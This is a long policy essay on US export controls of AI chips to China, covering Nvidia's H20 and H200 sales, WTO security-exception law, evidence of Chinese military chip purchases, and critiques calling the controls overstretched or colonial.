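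Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling to China. Huang has put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call. In the interview he accused his opponents of sacrificing the chip industry "for the benefit of one company", apparently meaning Anthropic, which has its own interest in the controls. He also asked Patel to accept that any additional sale by the American technology industry is beneficial, which is close to assuming the conclusion, since the dispute is about whether some sales do more harm than good.

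### The reply that chips help China at once

Chips add to Chinese computing power as soon as they are installed, while any dependence they create would benefit the United States over many years. Patel argued that every extra chip helps a lab train a better model or run more copies of it. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic withheld it from the public so that others could repair their systems first. Patel said that if a Chinese lab with more compute had reached that level earlier, American companies might not have had time to make those repairs.

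Amodei made a related objection at the event that Axios covered, that even older American chips can improve Chinese models, which then compete with American ones. If the goal is for the world to use American AI at every layer, a chip sale can help with hardware but hurt with models.

Huang answered that China already had enough compute to train a model like Mythos. He said its plentiful energy lets it make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Patel then asked how Chinese companies could both prefer Nvidia's chips and manage just as well without them. Huang saw no conflict, because people without a better option use the one they have. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Huang claims both that the sales would make no difference to China's compute and that they would decide whether its developers stay with CUDA.

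Huang could partly answer this objection by saying that Nvidia's advantage is convenience, and he did say at one point that its chips are better because they are easier to program. But engineers who lose less time to awkward software get more research out of the same number of chips. The more reason a Chinese lab has to stay with Nvidia, the more each sale helps that lab, and Huang never really addressed this.

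### What the controls have cost American firms

Nvidia's most visible loss came in spring 2025, when the H20 licence requirement left it with chips it could hardly sell outside China. Its next quarterly results included a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

Fortune (2025) reports that by October Huang was saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and he blamed American policy. But by then the administration had let H20 sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and Chinese officials had told the country's technology giants to stop buying Nvidia's chips. VectorShift puts Nvidia's H20 sales for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 at only about $50 million. *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives the company's total revenue for that quarter as $57 billion.

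The best evidence on the cost of export controls to American suppliers in general is a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, *Securing Technological Leadership* (2024). Crosignani, Han and colleagues collected by hand the names of 732 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List and two similar lists. About a third were universities and other institutions. The researchers then used a database of business relationships to identify the American companies that had been selling to these organisations, and compared those suppliers with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry.

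To measure the effect on share prices, they estimated how each supplier's shares would normally have moved given the wider market, and compared this with how the shares actually moved around the day BIS listed a customer. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the economists' own summary, gives the period as ten days before the announcement to twenty days after. The shares fell about 2.5 per cent more than expected, a loss of $857 million in market value for the average affected supplier and $130 billion for all of them together. Revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks became less willing to lend to these firms.

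The suppliers became 50 to 75 per cent more likely to end a relationship with a Chinese customer, including customers BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared that those customers would pass goods on. Over the next three years, the suppliers found no new buyers at home or in friendly countries to make up for the lost business. The listed Chinese firms, meanwhile, turned to domestic suppliers and bought more from foreign suppliers that the controls did not cover.

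These findings support Huang's complaint that controls hurt the companies whose technology they are meant to protect. They are weaker evidence about AI chips, because the data end at about the time the country-wide chip rules began and the study mostly measures restrictions on particular buyers. The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, not lost sales. A policy that hurts suppliers may also still be worthwhile. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work in which export controls benefit the country that imposes them even though some of its firms lose value.

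The claim that Chinese sales are needed to pay for American research also looks doubtful, at least for Nvidia. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the affected suppliers' capital spending. In the quarter to July 2026, when Nvidia had very little licensed business in China, it reported revenue of $96.2 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, and operating income of about $64 billion. Nvidia can therefore pay for its research without Chinese customers, though a smaller chip designer might not be able to.

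Nvidia also has trouble making enough chips. If other customers are waiting for everything it can produce, a sale to China may replace another sale and add little to total revenue. Officials considered this problem when they wrote the H200 rule.

### The H200 as a test

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China. According to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), the administration wanted American chips to compete with Huawei in its home market. Sacks had supported the plan, but by that Friday he was no longer sure it would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, citing news reports.

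The Bureau of Industry and Security set the detailed conditions in January 2026. A chip qualified for case-by-case review if its TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, was well below the first limit. A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments of that product to US customers.

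The seller also had to certify that the exports would not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American buyers. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment in the United States, and the buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The easier review applied only to chips sent from the United States to buyers in China or Macau, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than at a subsidiary in Singapore.

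TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to go to the United States for testing and then back across the Pacific. The US government charged a 25 per cent tariff when they arrived in the United States, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The tariff also gave the government a financial interest in the sales. When the administration had earlier sought a share of H20 revenue, Axios pointed out that taking money from American chipmakers seemed at odds with a plan to help them win market share.

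Hardly any chips shipped for months, even though the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that "very few" shipments had taken place and that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

By then, the main obstacle was on the Chinese side. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that summer that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. But officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for running models.

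ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 chips in August under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep them, but it lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. AsiaOne's sources said that by early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

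Nvidia's own sales figures look too low to account for that stockpile. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. If that revenue covered 600,000 chips, the average price would be only $4,000. At $20,000 each, which is probably still cheap for an H200, the revenue would cover 120,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not counted most of the stockpile in those sales, or the estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

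On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She also left them out of its sales forecast, but the previous forecast had already assumed no Chinese data-centre revenue. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of the revenue Nvidia had expected for the quarter, so the company could afford to stop the shipments.

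Reuters notes that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Chinese import limits are one likely reason, but the timing suggests others. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned the week before the halt, and BIS filed the remote access rule the day before it. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of the halt. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, as saying that "national security dynamics" were changing its market.

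### Why Chinese officials refused what Chinese firms wanted

Chinese officials decided which chips the country would use, whereas the dependence argument is based on developers making that choice. The officials treated reliance on American chips as a danger to limit. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The Chinese government therefore protected Huawei's home market even while Washington was offering to let American companies compete in it.

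Officials also divided the work in a way that is awkward for Sacks and Krishnan's argument. Chinese labs were to use American chips for training, where Chinese chips compare badly, while Huawei and other Chinese suppliers got the growing business of running models. If that arrangement had lasted, China would have gained useful compute without giving Huawei's customers much reason to leave.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters had also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These are orders, not deliveries, but companies that no longer needed Nvidia would be unlikely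 to place them. The RTX chips also run CUDA, so the orders are better evidence than the H200 sales for Huang's view of what developers prefer. They also suggest that Nvidia can keep some of those developers without selling China its more powerful chips.

Huang could fairly object that Washington never properly tried his policy. In 2025 alone, it blocked the H20, allowed it again for a fee, and then offered the H200 with a tariff. A Chinese official planning for the next decade would be unwise to rely on such a supplier. A steadier policy in 2022, when Nvidia still dominated the market, might have worked better. But John Moolenaar's 2025 proposal to ration chip sales was openly intended to keep China dependent, so Chinese officials have reason to resist dependence even when the chips are available.

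The sales also did little to test the fear that they would quickly strengthen Chinese AI. A full allowance of 100,000 H200s would have given one company twice as many chips as Amodei thought DeepSeek had in January 2025. Several companies received far fewer, roughly 10,000, but that is still about thirteen times the most compute that a data centre can now rent to Chinese firms without an American licence.

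## The objection that national security is overstretched

Jensen Huang and his American opponents disagree about which chip sales serve national security, but both accept security as the right test. The Chinese government argues that the United States is misusing the term to cover commercial rivalry in a general-purpose technology, which shops and hospitals use as well as armies. Some trade lawyers and economists share part of this concern, though they usually express it more mildly.

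Two Chinese ministries repeated the charge on 17 November 2026, the day after the US Commerce Department issued the remote access rule. The foreign ministry's spokesperson said Washington had "overstretched the concept of national security", in the English wording of the state news agency Xinhua (*U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the United States had "generalized" the concept (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). In June the same ministry had accused Washington of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

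Calling national security a pretext is a more serious charge than calling the concept overstretched, because it implies that American officials do not believe their own explanation. The facts fit that charge poorly. The controls have cost Nvidia a large part of its Chinese business, which a government with purely commercial aims would be unlikely to give up unless it cared much more about selling AI models than about selling chips.

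American officials have given some support to the milder charge. John Moolenaar welcomed the remote access rule because it would keep chips from "ill-intentioned hands" and protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). When the Bureau of Industry and Security eased the rules for the H200 in January 2026, it cited a need to maintain "technological superiority". *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) traces this thinking to the slogan "economic security is national security". The slogan's premise, that a modern military depends on growth and innovation, is hard to dispute, but it would justify restricting almost anything that makes a rival richer.

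### How an issue becomes a security issue

Scholars of international relations call this process securitisation. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the idea in Copenhagen in the 1990s. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, and if the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that ordinary rules would forbid or slow down. The threat may be real. The theory examines what happens to the rules once people agree that a threat exists, and in particular who can still challenge the government's decisions.

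The H200 rule is a small example. BIS issued it without first proposing it, taking comments or delaying its effective date, because US export law exempts such rules from the usual procedure. BIS also exempted it from the administration's order on cutting regulation, saying its "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". Yet the rule made it easier to sell powerful chips to China, and several of its conditions protected American customers' place in the queue for chips.

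Other governments have widened their idea of security too. Export controls traditionally covered weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Svetlicinii and Su describe how the European Union extended the dual-use category in 2021 to goods that could be used for repression, while American officials now watch "emerging technologies" that may not have a military use yet. Japan and the Netherlands have restricted chip-making equipment, and Spain has added quantum computing to its national list.

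This is partly because the international system for agreeing on such lists has stalled. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new items. Governments that cannot get an item onto the common list add it to their own lists. China claims that the US lists contain about 2,800 items, roughly 1,000 more than the international ones.

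### What trade law allows

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main treaty on trade in goods under the World Trade Organization (WTO). It generally prohibits members from banning exports, and it requires them to treat all other members equally. A chip rule aimed at China appears to break both obligations, so the United States needs an exception.

Article XXI(b) contains the exception for security. It leaves a member free to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", if the action falls into one of these categories:

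- (i) it relates to "fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived";
- (ii) it relates to "the traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war", or to trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- (iii) it is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The United States reads the words "which it considers" as applying to the whole exception. This would make the exception self-judging, meaning that each member decides for itself whether it applies and no WTO panel can review that decision. The United States took this position in its reply to China's complaint about chips, calling national security a political matter, and repeated it in a procedural letter to Taiwan, which had asked to join the talks (USTR, the Office of the US Trade Representative).

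A WTO panel rejected that reading in April 2019, in a case Ukraine had brought against Russia. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that invoking Article XXI put the restrictions beyond review. No WTO panel had discussed the exception before, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*.

*The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade-law blog, contains the main paragraphs of the ruling. The panel let governments decide what their essential interests are and what protecting them requires. But it held that whether an action falls into category (i), (ii) or (iii) is an objective question that a panel can answer. It defined an "emergency" as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.

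It also required good faith, so a member may not escape its obligations by "re-labelling trade interests" as security interests. China accuses the United States of almost exactly this. A member must explain its security interest, in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict, and its measures must be at least plausible as a way to protect that interest.

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had been in a state of emergency since 2014 and its restrictions met the plausibility test. Economic considerations may also have played a part, and Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, re-examined the case to distinguish them from the security interests. The panel's test does not seem to require that security be the only motive, so evidence that American officials also want to win a commercial race would probably not be enough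 to defeat the chip controls.

In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, after the Commerce Department concluded that imports threatened national security by "weakening our internal economy". China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each complained to the World Trade Organization, and in December 2022 its panels rejected the US security claim in all four cases. According to *Trade: US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022), the panels held that the United States had not acted in time of war or other emergency, and recommended that it bring the tariffs into line with its obligations.

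### China's complaint about the chip controls

China filed its own complaint about the chip controls, DS615, on 12 December 2022, within days of the steel rulings. It argued that the United States was restricting civilian goods and commercial companies to hold back other countries' technology and keep its own lead. Its legal claims include discrimination between members and unlawful limits on exports, and extend to the WTO agreements on services, investment and patents.

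China has requested consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute, but does not seem to have requested a panel, which a complainant can normally do after 60 days. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as "pending", and in January 2026 the only filings on the page were two American letters from February 2023.

If a panel heard the case, the United States might rely on category (iii) and argue that its relations with China amount to an emergency. "Heightened tension" is not a demanding standard, and according to the blog post, American military operations abroad would meet it. The link between the chips and a security interest would then need only to be plausible, which should be easy to show for a processor that can help design missiles. But the steel panels declined to find an emergency, and the chip controls have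 continued through four years of ordinary trade and several presidential summits.

Svetlicinii and Su think category (ii) is the proper place for export controls in peacetime, and they read it as containing a "purpose test". The United States would have to show that the restricted goods were going, directly or indirectly, to a military establishment, and that it had good reason to believe this when it imposed the restriction. It could probably meet this test for a shipment to a Chinese defence university. It would have much more trouble with 20,000 chips for an online retailer's customer service, unless it had evidence that some of them would go to the army. The surveillance argument would not help, because this category covers supplies to the military and does not cover human rights.

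The word "indirectly" gives the United States some leeway. Article XXI also lets a member withhold information if disclosure would harm its security, so a panel might have to accept limited evidence. Svetlicinii and Su worry that this leaves room for protectionism. They still think that a ban on a whole country is harder to defend than a ban on military buyers, and that a panel could well find that parts of the US controls break the rules.

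Such a finding would have little practical effect. The losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its members. The panel's ruling is not binding while an appeal is pending. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Establishes Dispute Panel in China-US IRA Dispute* (2024) described a dispute over American labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, in which the United States also invoked security, as stuck "in limbo" for this reason.

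Even binding rulings can take a very long time to carry out. In April 2026 the United States delivered another status report, with a document number ending in 269, on a ruling about its duties on Japanese hot-rolled steel (USTR's *Statements by the United States* (2026)). China may have concluded that winning would be worth little. It also has export controls of its own, so it may not want a panel to define the security exception too narrowly.

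### Whether the chips are civilian

China told the WTO that semiconductors are mainly civilian goods. This is true of most chips that Chinese companies buy, but public records show that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), sought American AI chips before and after the controls began.

The earliest detailed study, *Silicon Twist*, was published in 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and describes a market that no longer exists. It examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and identified 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American-designed. Probably none of the chips needed an export licence at the time, and none of the seven suppliers was on an American restricted list.

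*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related tenders, or invitations for companies to bid, that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Military units wanted software to choose targets and to find American ships and submarines, and one unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.

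A tender shows only what the PLA wants, however, as the paper's title indicates. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects had led to anything the PLA adopted. Most budgets were small, none of the documents concerned a major weapons system, and secret purchases were missing. The tenders are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual ones, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

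Two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026. Their April 2026 paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Another buyer wanted a server with H20s, and a third, in 2024, wanted to rent time on a supercomputer with Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. The researchers could not estimate how many chips the PLA uses, and many tenders required Chinese technology.

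These requests contradict Huang's claim that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips. Its planners may well prefer to avoid them in a war, but some of its laboratories evidently want them for research.

The largest count by chip model comes from WireScreen, a commercial data company that sells this kind of intelligence. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name an AI chip by model, including 177 that name the A100, 70 the A800 and 58 the H100. Some of the A100 records may date from when the chip was still legal to sell, before October 2022. WireScreen writes of chips the PLA "has been acquiring", whereas The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* more cautiously describes the same records as requests.

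The purchases in these studies are mostly small. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Some of those institutions had ties to the military or intelligence services. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 computers for the National University of Defense Technology, at about $55 million. If each computer had eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the cluster would contain roughly 3,800.

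Public military records account for only a tiny part of the American chips smuggled into China, even on the lowest estimate of the total. Secret purchases would add to the military's share, perhaps greatly, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows by how much. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that the chips are purely civilian, but it is much weaker as proof that the military needs most of the computing power the controls are meant to deny China.

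### Weapons that need little computing power

Many military uses of AI need only a few chips. A drone or missile has to carry its processor, so the processor must be small and use little power. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study of Chinese military AI, suggested that the PLA might put AI into its equipment so that it could keep working when communications failed. A limit on data-centre chips has no immediate effect on such systems.

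Even the large language models in the tenders need little hardware. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and two H100s together have 160 gigabytes of memory, so the laboratory could run several copies on the chips it requested. The PLA could still easily buy sixteen H100s even if the controls cut China's total supply of chips by nine-tenths.

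McFaul and Bresnick answer that the Chinese military (PLA) benefits indirectly from American chips. Its units are asking for models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and DeepSeek trained its models on American chips. A PLA unit in Anhui wanted to connect such models to a training system for cyberattacks, and another unit wanted a model to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. If the controls slow the companies that train the models, the PLA will eventually have worse models.

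This is probably the best security argument for a broad chip ban, because it explains how chips in a civilian data centre could matter to an army. But it works only if the controls hold back Chinese AI as a whole. It also raises the overstretch problem again, since the military benefits from nearly every advance in the civilian economy. Supporters therefore need a reason to single out AI chips, such as how much they add to military power and how hard they are to replace. Calling the chips "dual-use" does not settle these questions of degree.

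### Why officials stopped relying on lists of buyers

A narrower policy would block only military buyers. The United States tried roughly that before October 2022, and CSET concluded at the time that it was failing. China's military bought chips through intermediaries and often got finished AI systems from universities and private companies that could buy American chips freely. CSET recommended basing controls on a chip's technical features instead, although it warned that a full embargo would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry.

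China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it even harder to tell military buyers from civilian ones. In 2014, Xi Jinping called for the armed forces to make more use of private innovation. A 2017 plan provided for military and civilian researchers to share laboratories and testing sites, and the State Council, China's cabinet, encouraged private firms to supply the PLA directly.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these were not under American sanctions. State-owned companies and defence-linked institutes still made up eleven of the top fifteen winners. The researchers could not tell whether China's military-civil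 fusion policy had caused the spread of private suppliers or the spread would have happened anyway.

WireScreen identified 374 firms in the supply chain behind the purchases it studied. Some had only one employee, and at least one switched from food trading to GPU distribution in a single day. Military buyers also asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase would look domestic. US officials working from a list of banned companies have little chance of stopping suppliers that can change their names so quickly.

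Military-civil fusion is therefore a reasonable answer to anyone who wants Washington to block only the Chinese army, but a less complete answer to the charge of overstretch. Other armed forces also buy civilian technology because it is often better and cheaper, and China could use the same reasoning to treat every large American technology company as part of the Pentagon. Fusion explains why it is hard to sell a dangerous product safely to a Chinese company, but officials still have to decide which products are dangerous. Samuel Bresnick, who worked on several of the CSET studies, has said that a "sledgehammer approach" has momentum because it is easy (CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*).

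### The growth of the "small yard"

Jake Sullivan's standard, meant to prevent overstretch, was a "small yard" with a "high fence", or strict restrictions on a few technologies. In April 2023 he said the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology and a small number of countries" that wanted to challenge the United States militarily.

The controls have since expanded from named firms such as Huawei to the whole of China, then to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, memory and more chip-making machines, and finally to rented compute. They now also cover shipments to Malaysia and Brazil, neither of which fits Sullivan's description. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in late November that Washington would tighten the rules again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic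 alternatives*.

Supporters can fairly say that much of this tightened existing controls without restricting more technologies. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is the same product as a chip in Shanghai, and controls that cover only chips inside China encourage evasion. This defence works for subsidiaries and rented compute, but less well for memory and chip-making tools, which are additional products, or for a Malaysian company that wants chips for Malaysian customers.

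The controls have also come to cover more chips without any new rule. The main threshold, a TPP of 4,800, was just low enough in 2022 to cover the A100, which Nvidia had introduced two years earlier and which scores about 5,000. A GPU in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems now scores about eight times as much. As ordinary data-centre chips improve, a fixed threshold covers more of them, including some no longer near the frontier. The easier review for the H200 partly corrected this but left the threshold unchanged.

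### Payment for permission to sell

The second Trump administration complicated the security argument when it took 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales and later charged a 25 per cent tariff on H200s bound for China. A payment to the US Treasury does not stop a chip from helping the PLA to design better missiles, and if the chip would not help, the government has little reason to require a licence.

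The administration could answer that a small risk is acceptable in return for a benefit. A charge also discourages some sales by raising the price, much as a pollution tax does. But a pollution tax is supposed to reflect the harm done, and officials do not appear to have based the 15 or 25 per cent charge on any estimate of military risk.

The other H200 conditions have a clearer purpose, which BIS said was to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's and to protect the supply of chips to American users. Those aims fit a government trying to preserve a lead better than one mainly trying to keep chips from weapons designers, because an H200 is just as useful to a weapons designer if American customers get theirs first.

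A WTO panel judging whether the controls were a plausible security measure would presumably ask about the payments. The payments mostly weaken the security case for requiring licences for the H20 and H200, since officials had decided they could tolerate sales of those chips. The government can still consistently refuse to let China buy the best US chips at any price.

### China's own security controls

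China uses the same kind of argument when it restricts exports. In 2023 its commerce ministry limited exports of some civilian drones because buyers might convert them to military use. Svetlicinii and Su point out that both sides in Ukraine were flying civilian drones over the battlefield. China has also cited security for its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

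The drone rule is narrower than the chip controls, since it covers high-performance models that soldiers were already using. The Chinese ministries can therefore still object that the United States goes too far. But they restricted drones, a mostly civilian product, because of what a foreign army might do with them, so they cannot reasonably object to the same reasoning behind the chip controls.

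## The objection that the controls are colonial

China also complains about the controls on behalf of poorer countries. On 4 December 2026, Beijing time, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology for the fourth time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (Wan and Cao, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry welcomed the vote, warned that the technology gap between rich and poor countries was widening, and condemned the use of export controls to build a "technology iron curtain".

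Other critics call the controls colonial. In their view, a few states control the production of a technology that almost every economy will need, and decide who may have it. Other countries can buy what those states agree to sell, supply them with minerals and data, or host their data centres. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), which grew out of an expert workshop on the chip industry, warns that countries without access to chips become "consumers of black-boxed technologies imported from the Global North" (the rich countries).

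The word "colonial" covers at least four complaints here:

- Unequal status: Washington ranks countries without their consent.
- Dependence: Washington can withdraw access that a country has come to rely on.
- Blocked development: latecomers cannot get the tools that today's leaders used.
- Extraction: poorer countries supply minerals, data, water and power, while most of the profit goes abroad.

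A person can accept one of these and reject the rest, and export controls are not equally to blame for all four.

### How much of this the controls cause

The unequal status comes almost entirely from the controls. The Diffusion Rule sorted buyers into three tiers by country, not by how much they could pay, as a market would. ORF America, the Washington affiliate of an Indian think tank, called the earlier controls on China "understandable" but saw "unchecked paranoia" in the worldwide rules. The tiers are gone, but the November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries still exempts American cloud companies and not their local competitors. This exemption is probably the best single piece of evidence for the colonial charge, because the US government is favouring American companies over local ones in those countries. BIS could reply that it can more easily punish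 an American company if chips go missing.

Brazil's access to advanced computers has depended on US approval before. According to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, American officials argued for years in the 1980s over whether to let India buy a supercomputer, and eventually licensed a mid-powered one. Two years later, they faced the same question about Brazil and Israel.

Other countries would depend on American firms even without the controls. *Silicon Borders* explains that AI infrastructure tends towards a natural monopoly, a market that a single provider can serve most cheaply. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more user costs very little, so the biggest companies can spread their costs over the most customers. Three American firms have about 65 per cent of the world's cloud market. The controls add to this dependence because they let the US government order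 those firms to stop serving customers abroad.

Ahmad (2026), in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, makes this complaint from Pakistan, which has lived through decades of American sanctions over its nuclear programme. Under that system, he writes, expertise was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". As a recent example, he cites the US Commerce Department's decision in June 2026 to briefly bar foreigners from using two American AI models. He also notes that Washington banned the H20 chip and allowed it again within months, and argues that nobody can plan a university or a health system around such rules.

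Owning chips leaves a user less dependent on American companies than renting them or using a hosted model. A chip in a Malaysian university keeps working if US policy changes, while an American company can switch off a rented chip or a hosted model at once. Dario Amodei gave this ability to cut off access as a reason to prefer renting chips to Chinese labs over selling them. Controls that stop the university from buying chips but let it rent them therefore make it more dependent. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) similarly argues that limits based on computing power force poorer countries to rely on software and infrastructure from richer ones.

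Responsibility for blocked development is harder to assign. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* blames both high capital costs and export restrictions, without separating their effects. For a country with unreliable electricity and little money, the main obstacle is probably the price of a data centre, and a licence would not help if it cannot afford the chips. The controls matter more to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, where companies can pay for large data centres and power them.

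The objection about extraction has the least to do with export controls. Common Dreams' *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism* (2026) warns that countries could become "permanent digital tenants paying rent on their own minerals, water, and data". Abolishing every BIS licence requirement would not make mining companies pay more for cobalt or copper. A rule that keeps a data centre out of a country also saves the water and electricity the centre would have used, although the country loses the investment. People who worry mainly about extraction would get more from changes to tax, labour and competition law than from looser chip rules.

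### The ideas behind the charge

Much of this thinking goes back to dependency theory, which began in Latin America in the mid-twentieth century. Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who ran the UN's economic commission for the region, divided the world economy into an industrial centre and a periphery that sold it raw materials. He argued that raw materials tended to lose value against manufactured goods. If a tractor costs 100 sacks of coffee one decade and 150 the next, a grower has to produce more coffee to buy the same tractor. Later writers such as Andre Gunder Frank went further and argued that trade with the centre kept the periphery poor.

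Frank's version is hard to reconcile with complaints about chip controls. If ties to the centre cause poverty, a country that cannot buy American chips might be better off, because it would have to build its own industry. The chip industry's history also counts against it. Taiwan and South Korea, both former Japanese colonies, grew rich by trading with the centre and now make most of the world's AI chips and their memory. Taiwan's industry started with technology that it licensed from RCA, an American company, in 1976, so its history is fairly good evidence for the view that latecomers need access to foreign technology.

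*Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), by the economist Ha-Joon Chang, makes the best-known case about latecomers. Its title borrows an image from the nineteenth-century German economist Friedrich List. Chang argued that rich countries had built up their industries with tariffs, subsidies and copied technology, and then pressed poorer countries not to do the same. Most of his argument concerns trade rules and loan conditions that restrict poor countries' governments. Chip controls restrict access to hardware instead, so Malaysia can still subsidise any industry but may be unable to get the processors.

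Britain's old controls on machinery are a closer match. Parliament barred skilled workers from emigrating until 1825 and restricted exports of machinery until 1842, partly to protect the textile industry. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 despite the ban and rebuilt the machines there from memory. The United States industrialised anyway, which suggests that such controls can fail, but they may still have harmed countries that received fewer skilled emigrants.

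The legal sources are weaker than the historical ones. The UN General Assembly stated in its 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development that all people are entitled to take part in and benefit from development, and that states should cooperate to remove obstacles to it. The United States cast the only vote against. The declaration is not binding, though the Human Rights Council has since sent the Assembly a draft treaty, according to a United Nations press summary.

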